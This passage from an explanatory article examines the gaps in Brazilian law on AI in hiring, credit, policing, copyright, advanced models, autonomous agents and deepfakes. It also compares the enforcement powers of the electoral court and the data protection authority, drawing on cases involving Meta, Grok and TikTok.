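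| Copyright in training data | General copyright law, with no rule on AI training | Copyright chapter: disclosure, refusal and payment |
| Safety of advanced models | No explicit duty to test before release | Rules on general-purpose and generative AI |
| Autonomous agents | Ordinary liability of the company that uses them | No provision specific to agents |

Existing law covers only part of the problem, as hiring shows. If software rejects a job applicant, she can use the data protection law to request a review, but only if the decision was based solely on automated processing, and the law does not require a human to carry out the review. If a recruiter approved the software's list with one click, the company can argue that the decision was not solely automated. She can still sue for discrimination, but the evidence is in the company's records. The AI bill would at least make companies test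 for discrimination before anyone sues.

Someone refused a loan has the same right to request a review, since the data protection law expressly mentions credit profiles, but would gain less from the AI bill. The ANPD has less authority over policing because the law does not apply to data that the state processes solely for public security or criminal investigation. Someone wrongly identified by facial recognition has to rely on the criminal courts, public defenders or prosecutors.

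Until Congress passes the bill's copyright chapter, musicians and publishers have to bring claims under a law that does not mention AI training.

For advanced models, the main gap is the lack of an explicit requirement to test them before launch. Valente told Dias that the bill would make companies assess and test systems at that stage, an obligation that "doesn't explicitly exist" today. The authorities could therefore investigate Grok only after people had used it to make the images. Valente and the legal scholar Yasmin Curzi argue that the bill, which already bans systems that facilitate the production of child abuse material, should class image generators without basic filters as an excessive risk. Chambers lists the treatment of generative models among the points that deputies may still change, so the bill's effect on advanced models is uncertain.

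Autonomous agents can send messages, place orders and operate other software. Lawyers at Mansur Murad expect the company that deploys an agent to remain responsible for the agent's actions. That helps people the agent harms, but it does not limit the agent's access or require a way to shut it down. Under the bill, an agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk because of its use, but one that runs a company's purchasing might not.

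The ANPD has come closest to supervising autonomous agents through its regulatory sandbox, in which companies test systems under the agency's oversight. One of the three participants, Metatext, is developing a tool to secure such agents. The sandbox was due to run until December 2026. The agency can learn from it how these systems fail, but the sandbox does not require companies outside it to change their products.

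Deepfakes of people who are not candidates also lack a specific rule, unless they are sexual or otherwise criminal. Constitutional and civil law protect a person's image and voice, so someone whose voice is cloned for an advertisement can sue. But no general law requires the advertiser to label the voice as synthetic. A Brazilian government report on deepfakes recommends changes to the AI bill, including a legal definition of "deepfake".

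### Why an electoral court cannot fill the gaps

The TSE's authority comes from election law, so it cannot regulate a bank's credit model or a hospital's diagnostic tool, however harmful. Its March deadline also makes it slow to respond to new products for most of the year, whereas the government could issue its decree in May and have it in force by July.

The court also decides case by case, after someone entitled to sue notices a violation. The ANPD can question seven AI providers at once without waiting for a victim to come forward. This approach suits harms caused by a product's design, because one weak filter can affect thousands of people who never learn what happened.

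The TSE is also limited by its technical capacity. Its judges had to rely on Meta's documents in the case against the company, whereas the ANPD's staff tested Grok themselves. But the ANPD's critics think it acts too slowly, so technical staff do not guarantee faster enforcement.

Small foreign firms are difficult for either body to reach. If an app's developer has no known address in Brazil, the ANPD writes by email and, if that fails, publishes an official notice, which the developer can easily ignore. But the agency also monitors the app stores, and a store can remove an app even if nobody can find its developer. This does not help against services people use through a website.

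### The advantage of a narrow mandate

A regulator with a narrow remit can enforce its rules more consistently than one responsible for all of AI. The TSE has a known group of candidates and parties, a fixed campaign period and judges throughout the country. Election day gives it a reason to decide quickly. It fined Meta within weeks of the run-off, whereas the ANPD's inspection of Grok was still open after seven months. If Congress asked the electoral courts to handle cases about AI in hiring and credit as well, those cases would compete with campaign disputes for judges' time.

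The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the TSE. Its judges were checking whether Meta had obeyed specific orders, which is easier than deciding how an image generator should work. The ANPD also punished TikTok far more heavily. But the argument explains why a short rule on labels or the last 72 hours of a campaign can have a clearer effect than a broad duty to use AI responsibly.

A narrow subject does not by itself make a rule easy to enforce. The TSE's ban on chatbots recommending candidates is narrow, but ITS Rio found chatbots ranking candidates after it took effect. Campaign rules are easier to enforce because candidates need a place on the ballot, and doctors similarly need the medical councils' permission to practise. An AI company needs no licence from the TSE or the ANPD to offer a chatbot.

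The TSE has some influence over companies that want to operate openly during an election, because it can refuse to register a company to sell election advertising if the company has no compliance plan. X filed a plan covering Grok with the TSE in August, although X Brasil had told the government in January that it could not intervene in how the platform worked. The ANPD had no comparable registration to withhold when it asked X to stop Grok from undressing people in images.
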